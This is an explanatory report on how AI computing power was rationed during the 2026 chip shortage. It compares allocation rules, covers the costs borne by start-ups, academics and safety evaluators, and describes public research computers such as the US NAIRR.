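# Who gets computing power when it is scarce, and what that means for AI safety research

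## What it means to ration computing power

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The industry measures it in chips, money or GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU). In 2026, AI companies wanted more compute than chip makers and data-centre builders could supply, so sellers had to choose which customers to serve. Rationing means sharing out a scarce good by any rule other than letting the price rise until demand equals supply.

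The choice of rationing rule matters for AI safety because people who test models for dangerous behaviour or try to make them safer need the same chips as the companies that sell the models, but their work earns less than it is worth to others. Governments have faced similar scarcity when sharing out airport slots, radio frequencies, emission permits and fishing quotas, and have often favoured existing holders.

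### The layers of compute

Compute reaches its users through four layers. The bottom layer is the chips. The second is the data centres, which supply power, cooling and network links. The third is the companies that rent out clusters, or groups of linked chips. These include cloud companies and neoclouds, which are companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius whose main business is renting out AI chips. The top layer is access to a finished model, which users send questions to over the internet while the chips stay with the developer.

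Any of these can run short while the others are plentiful, and the same is true of the parts of a chip. A leading AI chip needs logic dies to do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data, and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. More logic factories would have done little to increase the supply of AI chips that year. In late 2025, Microsoft was short of powered buildings rather than chips. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported.

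Some users can get round a shortage by moving to a different layer, such as buying chips instead of renting them. Start-ups that lease chips and resell the capacity began buying their own when they struggled to rent enough, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Higher rents do not affect a university that owns its machines until it has to replace them. But chips do not help someone who needs a particular model if its developer restricts access. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic was limiting its newest model to roughly forty organisations, for reasons of both capacity and security, as the investor Tunguz (2026) noted, and other organisations could not get access by renting more computing power.

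### Why sellers ration instead of raising the price

Rents for AI chips rose steeply in 2026, so price partly determined who got computing power. Sellers at different layers of the supply chain had different reasons for not raising prices further.

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, says it allocates them "first in, first out". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026 that a customer's place in the queue depends on when it submits a purchase order, though a customer whose data centre is not ready may have to let another go ahead. He said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because customers must be able to rely on a quoted price. The interviewer suggested that Nvidia spreads scarce chips around to keep neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) in business. Huang denied this, though he had just said that without Nvidia's support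 CoreWeave would not exist, and Nscale and Nebius would not be what they are today.

Gilbert and Klemperer (2000) showed in *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* that a seller may earn more by fixing a price at which some customers can't get all they want, if customers must spend money they can't recover before they can buy. Suppose a start-up has to spend $1 million on software before it can use chips worth $4 million to it. If it expects the seller to charge the full $4 million once chips are scarce, it won't buy the software. At a fixed price of $2.5 million and an 80% chance of supply, it expects to gain $1.2 million, which covers the software. The fixed price therefore brings the seller more customers, but some chips go to buyers who value them less than others who were turned away.

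Developers of finished models have a simpler problem, which is that subscribers pay a flat monthly fee but differ in how much they cost to serve. The researcher Lennart Heim explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that a customer who uses a model ten times as heavily costs roughly ten times as much. Developers therefore set rate limits, which cap how much a customer may use a model in a given time. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models were hitting their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Heim thought companies preferred such limits to higher prices because everybody then gets at least some use, but he expected prices to rise eventually.

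Neoclouds ration by contract length because they depend on debt. They sell mostly through offtake contracts, in which one customer takes all or most of a new data centre's capacity, usually for four or five years, and pays whether or not it uses the chips. According to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, a neocloud cannot buy chips without financing and cannot get financing without signed offtake contracts. It needs a long contract to get the loan, so it may well prefer one to a short contract at a higher hourly rate. In spring 2026, CoreWeave both raised prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz.

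### Seven rules and a thousand chips

Suppose a provider has 1,000 chips. Two large AI labs want 600 each for five years and offer $5 per chip per hour. Ten start-ups want 20 each for one year at $4. A university wants 50 at $2, also for a year. An independent evaluator, a body outside the AI companies that tests their models, wants 100 for two weeks and offers $6. Together, these customers want 1,550 chips. The labs will accept fewer chips than they ordered.

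When computing power is rationed by price, the provider fills the highest hourly bids first. The evaluator gets its 100 chips, the labs share 900, and nobody else gets any. After two weeks the evaluator leaves and the labs take over its chips.

In a **queue**, the allocation depends on who orders first. If the labs do, they take all 1,000. If they order last, the smaller users get their 350 and the labs split the remaining 650. Large companies can usually plan further ahead. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that by April 2026 customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4, an Amazon chip due in 2027.

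A one-year minimum contract excludes the evaluator, even though its bid is the highest. The labs then outbid the remaining buyers and take all the computing power. A three-year minimum would also exclude the start-ups and the university.

**Past use.** Grandfathering gives existing users rights in proportion to their past use, much as airlines keep historic rights to airport slots. If one lab held 500 chips last year, the other 400, and five of the ten start-ups 20 each, they would keep those chips and the other five start-ups would get none. An evaluator that rented 100 chips for two weeks last year would get only about four, its average over the year.

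In a **lottery**, each of the 14 applicants gets one ticket, and the provider serves them in the order of the draw. A small applicant misses out only if both labs are drawn before it, which happens one time in three.

**Judged merit.** A panel ranks the requests. If it puts public benefit first and small firms second, the labs get the remaining 650 chips. A panel that cared most about advancing the frontier might reverse that order. The US National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme, which shares out research computers, mixes methods by approving small requests quickly and putting large ones through competitive review (Allen and Taufer, 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*).

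In a **set-aside**, the provider reserves part of the supply for a named class of users. If it holds 150 of 1,000 chips for universities and evaluators, both get what they asked for, and the labs outbid the start-ups for the other 850. In a private example, the start-up investor Y Combinator launched a GPU cluster in July 2026 for its own portfolio companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *硅谷AI现状*, a Chinese report on Silicon Valley's scramble for chips.

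| Rule | Two labs | Ten start-ups | University | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Queue, labs order first | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queue, labs order last | 650 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| One-year minimum, then price | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Past use | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery (average over many draws) | 767 | 133 | 33 | 67 |
| Merit, public benefit first | 650 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
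| Set-aside of 150, then price | 850 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The contract minimum makes sense for the provider, because one lab's full order is worth $131.4 million over five years and the evaluator's is worth $201,600. For the evaluator, the minimum amounts to a huge price rise. If it rented 100 chips for a year at $5 per chip-hour and used them for two weeks, each chip-hour it used would cost about $130. It could try to sublet the chips for the other fifty weeks, if the provider allowed it. The rule can also waste chips. If the second lab refused a partial order, the provider would serve one lab, the start-ups and the university, and leave 150 chips idle while turning away the evaluator, which was willing to pay the top price for 100 of them.

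The set-aside also costs the provider money, mostly because chips sit idle. Leaving the evaluator's 100 chips empty for the other fifty weeks of the year loses $4.2 million, out of the $43.8 million that the whole cluster would earn at $5. Selling the university 50 chips at $2 instead of $5 loses another $1.3 million a year. A set-aside for short jobs is therefore cheap only if other short jobs follow, or if ordinary customers can use the chips in between.

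### What the four groups at risk need

Small developers, academics, independent evaluators and safety teams inside AI companies are the most likely to lose out when chips are scarce, and they need quite different things.

A small developer typically wants tens of chips soon, for a year or less. It doesn't know how many it will need in year three, or whether it will still exist by then. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of Nebius, told The Information that start-ups signed three- and four-year deals in the GPU shortage of 2022 despite this uncertainty. Wallstreetcn reports that some cloud companies now also ask for a guarantor and up to 30% of the contract's value in advance. At 30%, a three-year contract requires almost eleven months' rent upfront. A firm that can easily pay each month's bill may still be unable to meet these terms.

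Academics mostly work on a much smaller scale. In a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Training one model across several chips also goes far better when fast links join them, and 70% of the academics surveyed in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) had such links. A research project can often wait a few weeks for a turn on a shared machine, so a queue is easier for academics to bear than an auction.

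An evaluator cannot wait for computing power, because its busiest weeks fall just before a developer releases a model, and the developer picks the date. The evaluator also needs access to the model itself. If the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are open to download, 100 rented chips are enough. If the model is unreleased and closed, it runs on the developer's own servers, and the evaluator needs permission, a generous rate limit and enough of the developer's chips to run long tests.

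Safety teams inside the companies can usually get access to the unreleased model, but they compete with colleagues for compute, and no market price settles who gets it. In a filing quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan also calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went on things other than paying customers. This figure doesn't show how much safety research got, and the 5% share for safety in Gan's model is an assumption. In that model, safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so compute for safety is generally worth more early in a period of fast progress, and a promise of chips next year is a poor substitute for chips now.

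### Crowding out and high cost

A large buyer crowds out a small one when the small one would have got the compute if the large one had not been buying. The comparison has to hold the small buyer's budget and needs constant, because a change in either could also explain the difference.

Suppose the two labs were not in the market and running a chip cost the provider $3 an hour. The start-ups would get everything they asked for, which means the labs had crowded them out. The evaluator would probably get what it wanted too, since a provider with hundreds of idle chips has little reason to insist on a one-year minimum. The university would still get nothing, because its $2 an hour would not cover the provider's cost. A subsidy of $1 an hour would solve this, but with the labs in the market, the university would need a subsidy of $3 an hour to match their bids. A modest subsidy would not help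 the evaluator while it faced the contract minimum.

Low access is therefore weak evidence of crowding out. Four GPUs per academic may be too few, but academics might have had only four even if computing power were plentiful. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) offers somewhat stronger evidence. It found that teams made up only of academics became rarer in compute-heavy research, especially on foundation models (large general-purpose models), as the gap in computing resources between industry and universities widened. But the paper reports only that the two trends "coincided". Companies were also hiring researchers away from universities in those years, and some academics may have preferred to build on models that industry had already trained.

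A refusal to sell is better evidence of rationing, if the buyer had the money. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that some of the largest neoclouds stopped selling single nodes (servers of eight GPUs) in spring 2026, so a customer who wanted only one could not get it from them at any price. Price changes over time are also useful evidence. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, charged small renters more than its biggest customers until late November 2026. As the market cooled, it cut the small renters' prices to about the same level. If the premium had only covered the extra trouble of serving small customers, it should have remained after the market cooled.

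When an organisation loses access to computing power, it may be unclear who got it instead. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a start-up that loses a cluster has not necessarily lost it to a leading lab. Reallocation is easier to trace inside a company. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Showing that a safety team had lost compute in this way would require the company's records of what the team asked for, what it got, and which project received the rest.

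## How small developers fared in the AI chip shortage of 2026

In October 2025, a one-year contract to rent an H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, cost about $1.70 an hour. By March 2026, the same contract cost $2.35. These figures come from SemiAnalysis, which follows the chip industry and runs a monthly survey of more than a hundred buyers and sellers. The rise of almost 40% understates the trouble small developers had, because buyers willing to pay the new price often still found no chips to rent. Rents didn't begin to fall until the autumn.

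### Why old chips became dearer

Most people in the industry had expected rents for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, to fall as the newer Blackwell chips arrived, because Blackwell does the same work much more cheaply. Financial analysts had even criticised cloud companies for assuming in their accounts that a chip would earn money for six years.

Demand grew faster than anyone had planned for. Coding agents, programs that use a model to carry out long, multi-step tasks, need far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about three months later. Image and video generators added to demand, as did open-weight models, which any company can download and run on rented chips.

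A memory shortage also limited supply. In early 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four and five times their levels a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the added cost of parts, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected returns had shrunk.

By March, on-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour without a commitment, had sold out for every type of chip. Customers who already had on-demand machines kept them even when the price rose. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 Hopper chips, a modest cluster for a start-up, half the providers it asked had none left. Cloud companies had already sold all the capacity due to open before August or September. Customers on Amazon's cloud were paying $14 an hour for B200s, a type of Blackwell chip, on spot terms, which let Amazon take the machine back at short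 notice.

SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals and sells price data to investors. It sees deals that never appear in public listings, but it probably hears most from buyers who are still searching, so its anecdotes may exaggerate the shortage. The price index is more reliable because it also covers sellers.

### How far demand outran supply

According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), demand for tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing about 3.4-fold. At those rates, if demand and supply were equal at the start of a year, demand would be nearly three times supply by the end, assuming prices and model sizes stayed the same.

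To estimate supply, Epoch AI took the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold in large racks by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It calculated how fast they could produce tokens if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, then lowered the result to match 111 measured runs of a closely related model. By this estimate, the chips can produce 20 billion tokens a second if users send 8,000 tokens at a time and get 1,000 back, but only 500 million if users send 128,000 tokens.

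This sensitivity to request length helps explain how a shortage could come so suddenly. Ordinary chatbot use was well within capacity, since Epoch AI calculated that the Blackwell chips alone could have handled all the world's token traffic at short and medium request lengths. But coding agents send long requests, because they keep rereading the code they are working on. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, which could exceed what the chips can produce at the longest request length.

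Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. The 10-fold growth rate comes from token counts for Google and the whole industry, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models were. A small model needs far fewer chips per token, so token counts can rise 10-fold while demand for chips rises much less. Companies also changed their prices over the period, and models became more efficient to run. The direction of the estimate fits the rise in rents, but the actual gap could be much larger or smaller.

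### How sellers shared out the chips

Nvidia was the first to decide who got its chips. Companies get them sooner if they can order early and have a building with power ready. Nvidia's newest systems come in racks of 72 linked chips, more than many start-ups need, so most small developers depend on the cloud companies that Nvidia supplies.

Even large customers did not get everything they wanted. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab and also rents out chips, sought 30,000 racks, but analysts expected it to get about 20,000, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000* (2026). The company had lined up $40 billion for AI hardware, so money was probably not the only obstacle. The shortfall is consistent with a full order queue, but also with Nvidia spreading chips among several clouds, which its chief executive denies. Spreading chips would be better for small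 developers because it would give them more sellers to choose from.

The cloud companies then sold most of their new capacity to the largest labs through four- or five-year purchase contracts. A typical contract covers 50 or 100 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of the newest chips. It brings in as much revenue as dozens of small contracts, takes less sales work, and can secure a loan of the same length. Sometimes a giant cloud company such as Microsoft signs the contract and resells the capacity to a lab. The smaller cloud company can then borrow cheaply against the larger one's credit rating, which no start-up customer can match.

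The labs kept older chips that small developers might otherwise have rented. They renewed many H100 contracts from 2023 and 2024 that were due to end in 2026, in some cases for another four years. In a normal market, those chips would have become cheap used capacity. Instead, some customers paid exactly the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, for chips now a generation old. The labs also took shorter contracts while they waited for their new data centres, competing directly with start-ups.

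Start-ups and smaller labs were mostly left with the market for contracts of one to three years. Before the shortage, several neoclouds would compete for such a customer because they feared idle chips. In 2026, neoclouds could ask for more money upfront and choose start and end dates that filled gaps in their schedules. CoreWeave's move from a one-year to a three-year minimum was part of the same shift. Some smaller firms responded by offering to sign for more than four years and pay over 20% upfront. This was sensible for each firm, but those that booked extra years to be safe left fewer chips for others.

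| Length of contract | Usual customers | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four to five years | Large AI labs | Labs reserved very large clusters well in advance |
| Three months to about three years | Start-ups and smaller labs | Rents rose, and sellers asked for longer terms and more prepayment |
| Under three months, or on demand | Customers with short or uncertain needs | Sold out |

In the on-demand market, providers set a fixed price and rarely change it, so when demand rises the machines run out, and whoever asks first gets the next free one. Prices can stay flat for weeks while a shortage gets worse. SemiAnalysis therefore treats the share of machines in use as a better sign of demand than the price.

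Some tenants split up their clusters and sublet the parts. This helps small developers, because a tenant may accept a short lease that the cloud company would refuse. But the small developer still pays the scarcity price, and the tenant, who rented the chips at the old price, can keep the difference.

### Limits for people who buy tokens

Many small developers pay to build products on another company's model instead of renting chips, so the shortage affected them through limits on use. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic cut its quotas at peak hours and gave users incentives to work at quieter times. This is an efficient way to ration because chips that would otherwise sit idle at night cost little extra to use. It helps developers who can leave a coding agent running overnight, but not those whose customers need their products at peak hours.

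The AI companies mostly kept their existing subscription prices and added more expensive tiers. OpenAI, for example, sold a $200 ChatGPT Pro plan alongside its $20 Plus plan. Light users paid the same as before, but heavy users had to accept usage limits or pay ten times as much. Rate limits can also delay outside testers, who may need to send a model thousands of questions in a short time.

Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that tokens had become much cheaper by November, although Epoch AI had expected a shortage to push up the price of tokens from large models. He attributes the drop to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses used more AI, but their spending on it slowed sharply, especially among the heaviest users.

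Small developers fared very differently depending on whether they bought tokens or rented chips. Between late August and late November, rents for B200 chips rose by 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49%, according to figures in Parekh. A major cost therefore roughly halved for start-ups that built on Anthropic's models, while the main cost rose by about half for those that rented B200s on short terms to run their own models.

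Inference start-ups, which rent chips, run open-weight models on them and sell the tokens, fared worst. Suppose one of them spent 60 cents on chips for every dollar of sales in August. If its rent rose by 48%, the same chips would cost 89 cents in November. If its token prices fell as much as Anthropic's, the same tokens would bring in 51 cents. It would have to get about 74% more tokens out of each chip just to cover the rent. That may be possible, because software for running models improves quickly, but it leaves little room for error. This pressure may help explain why some of these firms had begun to buy their own chips, as The Information reported.

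### What the shortage cost a small renter

A start-up that rented 64 H100s for a year would have paid about $953,000 at the October 2025 rate and $1.32 million at the March 2026 rate. The extra $364,000 is roughly the pay of two or three engineers.

The change in terms could cost more than the change in price. If the provider insisted on a three-year contract at the same hourly rate, with a fifth due in advance, the start-up would have to commit to $3.95 million and pay $790,000 of it upfront.

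SpaceX charged small customers more than large ones for newer chips. In late November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had been charging $15 to $15.50 per GPU-hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips. SpaceX had just cut this to between $10 and $12, about what Anthropic and Google were paying, Parekh reports. At the midpoints of these ranges, a customer with 64 chips had been paying 39% more than the large customers' rate, or about $199,000 extra a month.

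These figures come from one seller and one research firm. The large customers were spending far more. Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, and Google was paying $920 million a month under an agreement that runs to June 2029, according to *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Anthropic's contract also allows cancellation on 90 days' notice from early 2027, a term that many small customers could not get. If rents fall, Anthropic can renegotiate or leave, and if it leaves, SpaceX has to find another tenant. A start-up with a three-year minimum has to keep paying the old rent until the term ends.

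The losses of companies that never found chips are harder to measure. A start-up that gave up on training its own model, or switched to a smaller one, paid no inflated rent, so its losses don't appear in any price index. Small developers therefore lost more than the extra rent, though nobody can say how much more.

### The market turns

Rents for the newest chips began to fall first. Ornn, a GPU rental platform that publishes an index of prices in completed deals, recorded a peak for the B300 in mid-October and for the B200 and H200 in the second week of November. By late November the B300 had fallen 24% to $10.87 an hour, the H200 16% to $6.53 and the B200 almost 9% to $9.07, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a Chinese news agency's report. These prices are for short rentals, so they are not directly comparable with the $2.35 an hour that a one-year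 H100 contract cost in March.

The clearest sign of change was SemiAnalysis's report that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s at SpaceX. In the spring, labs had kept even older chips. SpaceX began offering the H200s to new tenants for use from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate when it made the offer. The discount suggests that SpaceX did not expect rents to recover by early 2027.

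Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, disputes that Anthropic is pulling back. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the agreement with SpaceX would not last beyond the middle of 2027. According to IT之家, Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably continue the agreement and wanted to rent far more. He may be right about new chips even if SemiAnalysis is right about the H200s, because a lab can return old chips while renting newer ones.

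Longer contracts became cheaper too. The Information found that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, had just rented B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average, but his contracts still ran for three to five years.

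Prices fell because several things happened at once. A new US rule stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres in South-East Asia, and sellers began redirecting some of those chips to American customers. Borrowing became more expensive, and delays in building data centres left AI companies with less use for new chips. Buyers also expected more supply. In June JPMorgan had estimated that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. SpaceX had particular reason to cut prices early, because most of its leases were short and it expected a large delivery of Nvidia's next chips.

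The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Part of it came from start-ups. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said that some young AI companies had rented more than they needed and were quietly trying to pass on the excess. One of them was a well-known company that earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, according to *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026). Firms may have held some of this surplus during the shortage itself, because they had booked extra capacity in case they could not get it later.

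The easing did not reach everyone. Musk said on 28 November that rents were falling for deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs but rising, in some cases significantly, for tightly connected clusters. He also said SpaceX's average price per GPU was still going up, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Tight connections matter mainly for training, when thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Capacity for 1,024 GPUs or more was still short in early December, even for customers willing to pay a premium, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026).

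Musk sells such clusters and benefits if customers believe prices are rising. His claim is also hard to reconcile with a 30% to 40% fall in multi-year rents, since customers for large clusters usually sign multi-year contracts. Both could be true if the fall was concentrated in smaller or more loosely connected clusters. In that case, a start-up that needs 64 chips to run a finished model could now rent them for less, but one that wants to train a competitive model would still struggle to get a large enough cluster.

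### Crowding out or a temporary premium

One reading of the year is that small developers paid a premium for a few months and then the market corrected itself. New supply arrived, the premium at SpaceX disappeared, and some start-ups ended up with spare chips. On this view, a rule protecting small buyers would have taken years to write and come into force after the problem had gone.

The labs' share of the world's AI compute gives this view some support. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Even with xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the leading labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies, open-weight models, and other uses such as choosing which posts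 and advertisements people see. Epoch AI is fairly confident about its estimate for OpenAI, because OpenAI published the power capacity of its data centres, but much less confident about Google and Meta, which use the same chips for many purposes.

But a buyer can cause a shortage without using most of the supply, because its share of new capacity matters more. Epoch AI expects the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about four-fold in 2026 and the world's about three-fold. If so, the two companies would take between 23% and 30% of the computing power added that year. Their share of what was for rent would be larger, because they rent nearly all of their chips, while Meta and Google keep many of theirs for themselves. Epoch AI calls OpenAI and Anthropic "the most likely culprits" behind the tight supply.

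The best evidence of crowding out comes from the spring, when some neoclouds refused to rent out single servers and the labs were renewing leases on the chips that small buyers were looking for. If the labs had let those leases expire, the chips would have gone back on the market within weeks. The number of chips was more or less fixed during those months, so the labs' renewals crowded out small developers.

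Over several years the case is weaker, because without the labs there would have been fewer chips to rent. Banks lend to neoclouds because the labs sign long contracts, and small customers can later rent the older chips that the labs give back. The 50,000 H200s are an example, although they will come too late for a company that needed them in March, especially a start-up with only nine months of cash.

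Some small developers will also keep paying the premium after the shortage ends. Suppose a start-up signed a three-year contract for 64 chips at $5 an hour in October, a total of $8.4 million, and rents then fell by 35%. It would pay $2.9 million more than a rival that signed after the fall. It could sublet the chips, but only at the new, lower rent. The neoclouds insisted on long contracts, which protected them and their lenders against a fall in prices but passed the risk to customers less able to bear it.

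The next shortage could be harder on small buyers if the largest labs keep growing faster than the industry. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the top two labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the total triples. The two labs would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doubts that this growth can continue, because spending on chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year and would have to more than double annually to sustain it.

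## How public research computers are shared among academics

Academics can avoid commercial rents by winning time on a public research computer. Governments and universities buy these machines, and researchers usually pay nothing to use them. If commercial rents rise, researchers keep the hours they have already been awarded. But because the hours are free, researchers request more than the machines can provide, so operators ration them, mostly by judging the merit of each request.

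### How a public machine divides its hours

The University of Utah planned to open a machine with 264 GPUs in 2026. Running nonstop, it could supply about 2.3 million GPU-hours a year. The operator of such a machine first decides who may apply, typically researchers at universities and non-profit institutions in the country or state that paid for it, and then gives each successful project a fixed number of hours, often to use within a year.

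Larger requests for computing time get closer scrutiny. A group asking for a few thousand hours may only have to submit an abstract and pass a quick staff check, while requests for a few million go to a panel of scientists that compares full proposals, often only once or twice a year. Newcomers can use a small award to show that their software runs well, since a panel is unlikely to grant them a million hours before they have done so.

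Unused hours normally expire when the award ends, because some projects start late or need less time than they asked for, and the machine would stand partly idle if the operator kept their hours indefinitely. Some centres also apply a use-it-or-lose-it rule during the year, taking hours back from projects that have fallen behind. This does little harm to a climate simulation that can run in any month, but it is worse for a safety team saving its hours to study a model that a company has yet to release.

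The US Department of Energy allots most of the time on its largest machines through yearly competitions but leaves each centre's director roughly 10% to 20% to give out as they choose. Directors can use this reserve for urgent work that can't wait for the next competition. Researchers whom the director already knows also have an advantage in getting this time.

Campus clusters often have another source of spare computing time. At Utah, some research groups have bought their own chips within the shared system, and other researchers can use about 400 of these as guests. The owners lose little as long as they can get their chips back when they need them.

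### The US National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR is a matching service that connects researchers with computers, cloud services, models and data from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. The private contributors include Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

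Atkins, Miller and Cuma (2026) describe the NAIRR Pilot's application process in *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*, a talk for researchers at Utah. Applicants can submit a proposal of under three pages at any time. Reviews take place roughly monthly, with at least two reviewers reading each proposal. A matching committee then finds resources for the proposals that pass, and may reduce the hours or offer a different machine. Successful applicants hear within three months and get access one to three weeks later.

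The whole process can therefore take almost four months, far too long for an evaluator who has to test a model before its release.

Every provider, including the companies, has a representative on the matching committee. This could deter a researcher who wants to expose a weakness in a company's product. Applicants can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the companies, but only if every resource they request is government-funded.

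NAIRR has no fixed share for safety work, but it gives six kinds of research priority over other proposals. The first on its list includes methods that improve "AI interpretability, security and trust". This priority helps safety researchers when reviewers already like their proposals, but it doesn't guarantee them an award in a month with many strong applications. Small companies have no guaranteed share either. NSF counts start-ups among the groups that NAIRR supports, but the "start-up projects" on its application page are small first awards for researchers who are preparing a larger request.

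NSF has published several totals for the NAIRR pilot. Around its second anniversary, the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. By September 2026, it had supported over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a total of about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, or 30 a month. The totals differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because the last one includes educators. They all leave out applicants NAIRR turned away, and they count a team with a few hundred computing hours the same as one with a million.

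### NAIRR's money and legal footing

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, according to Kelley (2026) in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September the agency announced an operations centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The five-year, $35 million award pays for a web portal, training, user support and coordination, but not a large stock of chips.

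Congress provided $30 million for the NAIRR pilot in the 2026 budget, according to Federal Budget IQ. At the March 2026 rate for one-year contracts, that would rent about 1,460 H100s for a year. Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX the same amount about every seven hours from December. NAIRR has more capacity than its budget alone would provide, because agencies and companies also contribute resources. But a company gives up more income by donating chips when rents are high, so its contribution may be least secure during a shortage.

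More money could come through regional projects. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme for state and regional AI hubs, which will combine public, industry and philanthropic money. But NSF's own budget is in doubt. It received $8.75 billion for 2026, and the president asked Congress to cut this to $3.96 billion for 2027. A House bill would give it $7 billion, a 20% cut, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

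The CREATE AI bill would write NAIRR into law, making it harder to abolish, and has supporters in both parties. Four senators reintroduced their version in April 2026, as ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* reported. The House Science Committee approved its own version by 29 votes to 0. LegiScan's *US HB2385* dated the approval to 25 June and, in early September, listed no further action on the House bill.

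The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would open NAIRR to people at American universities, non-profit institutions, federal agencies and federally funded research centres. Most American non-profit evaluators would therefore qualify, as would government staff who test AI models and can show that their work requires access. Small companies would normally need to have already received federal funding, which would exclude many start-ups. NSF and the White House science office could together add other categories of user. The amendment reserves no share for safety research or small firms.

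It also authorises no particular sum. NSF would have to offer a free tier, sized according to appropriations and expected costs and demand, and could charge for anything beyond it. If chips became more expensive and Congress kept the budget flat, the free tier would have to shrink just as more academics needed it. Federal agencies would contribute only "as practicable and appropriate". Earlier proposals for NAIRR involved spending $2.25 billion, which would take 75 years at $30 million a year.

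California's Senate Bill 53, passed in September 2025, created a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, and the CalCompute part of the law takes effect only once the legislature provides money, so CalCompute could not help anyone during the 2026 shortage.

### Priority users in Britain and the European Union

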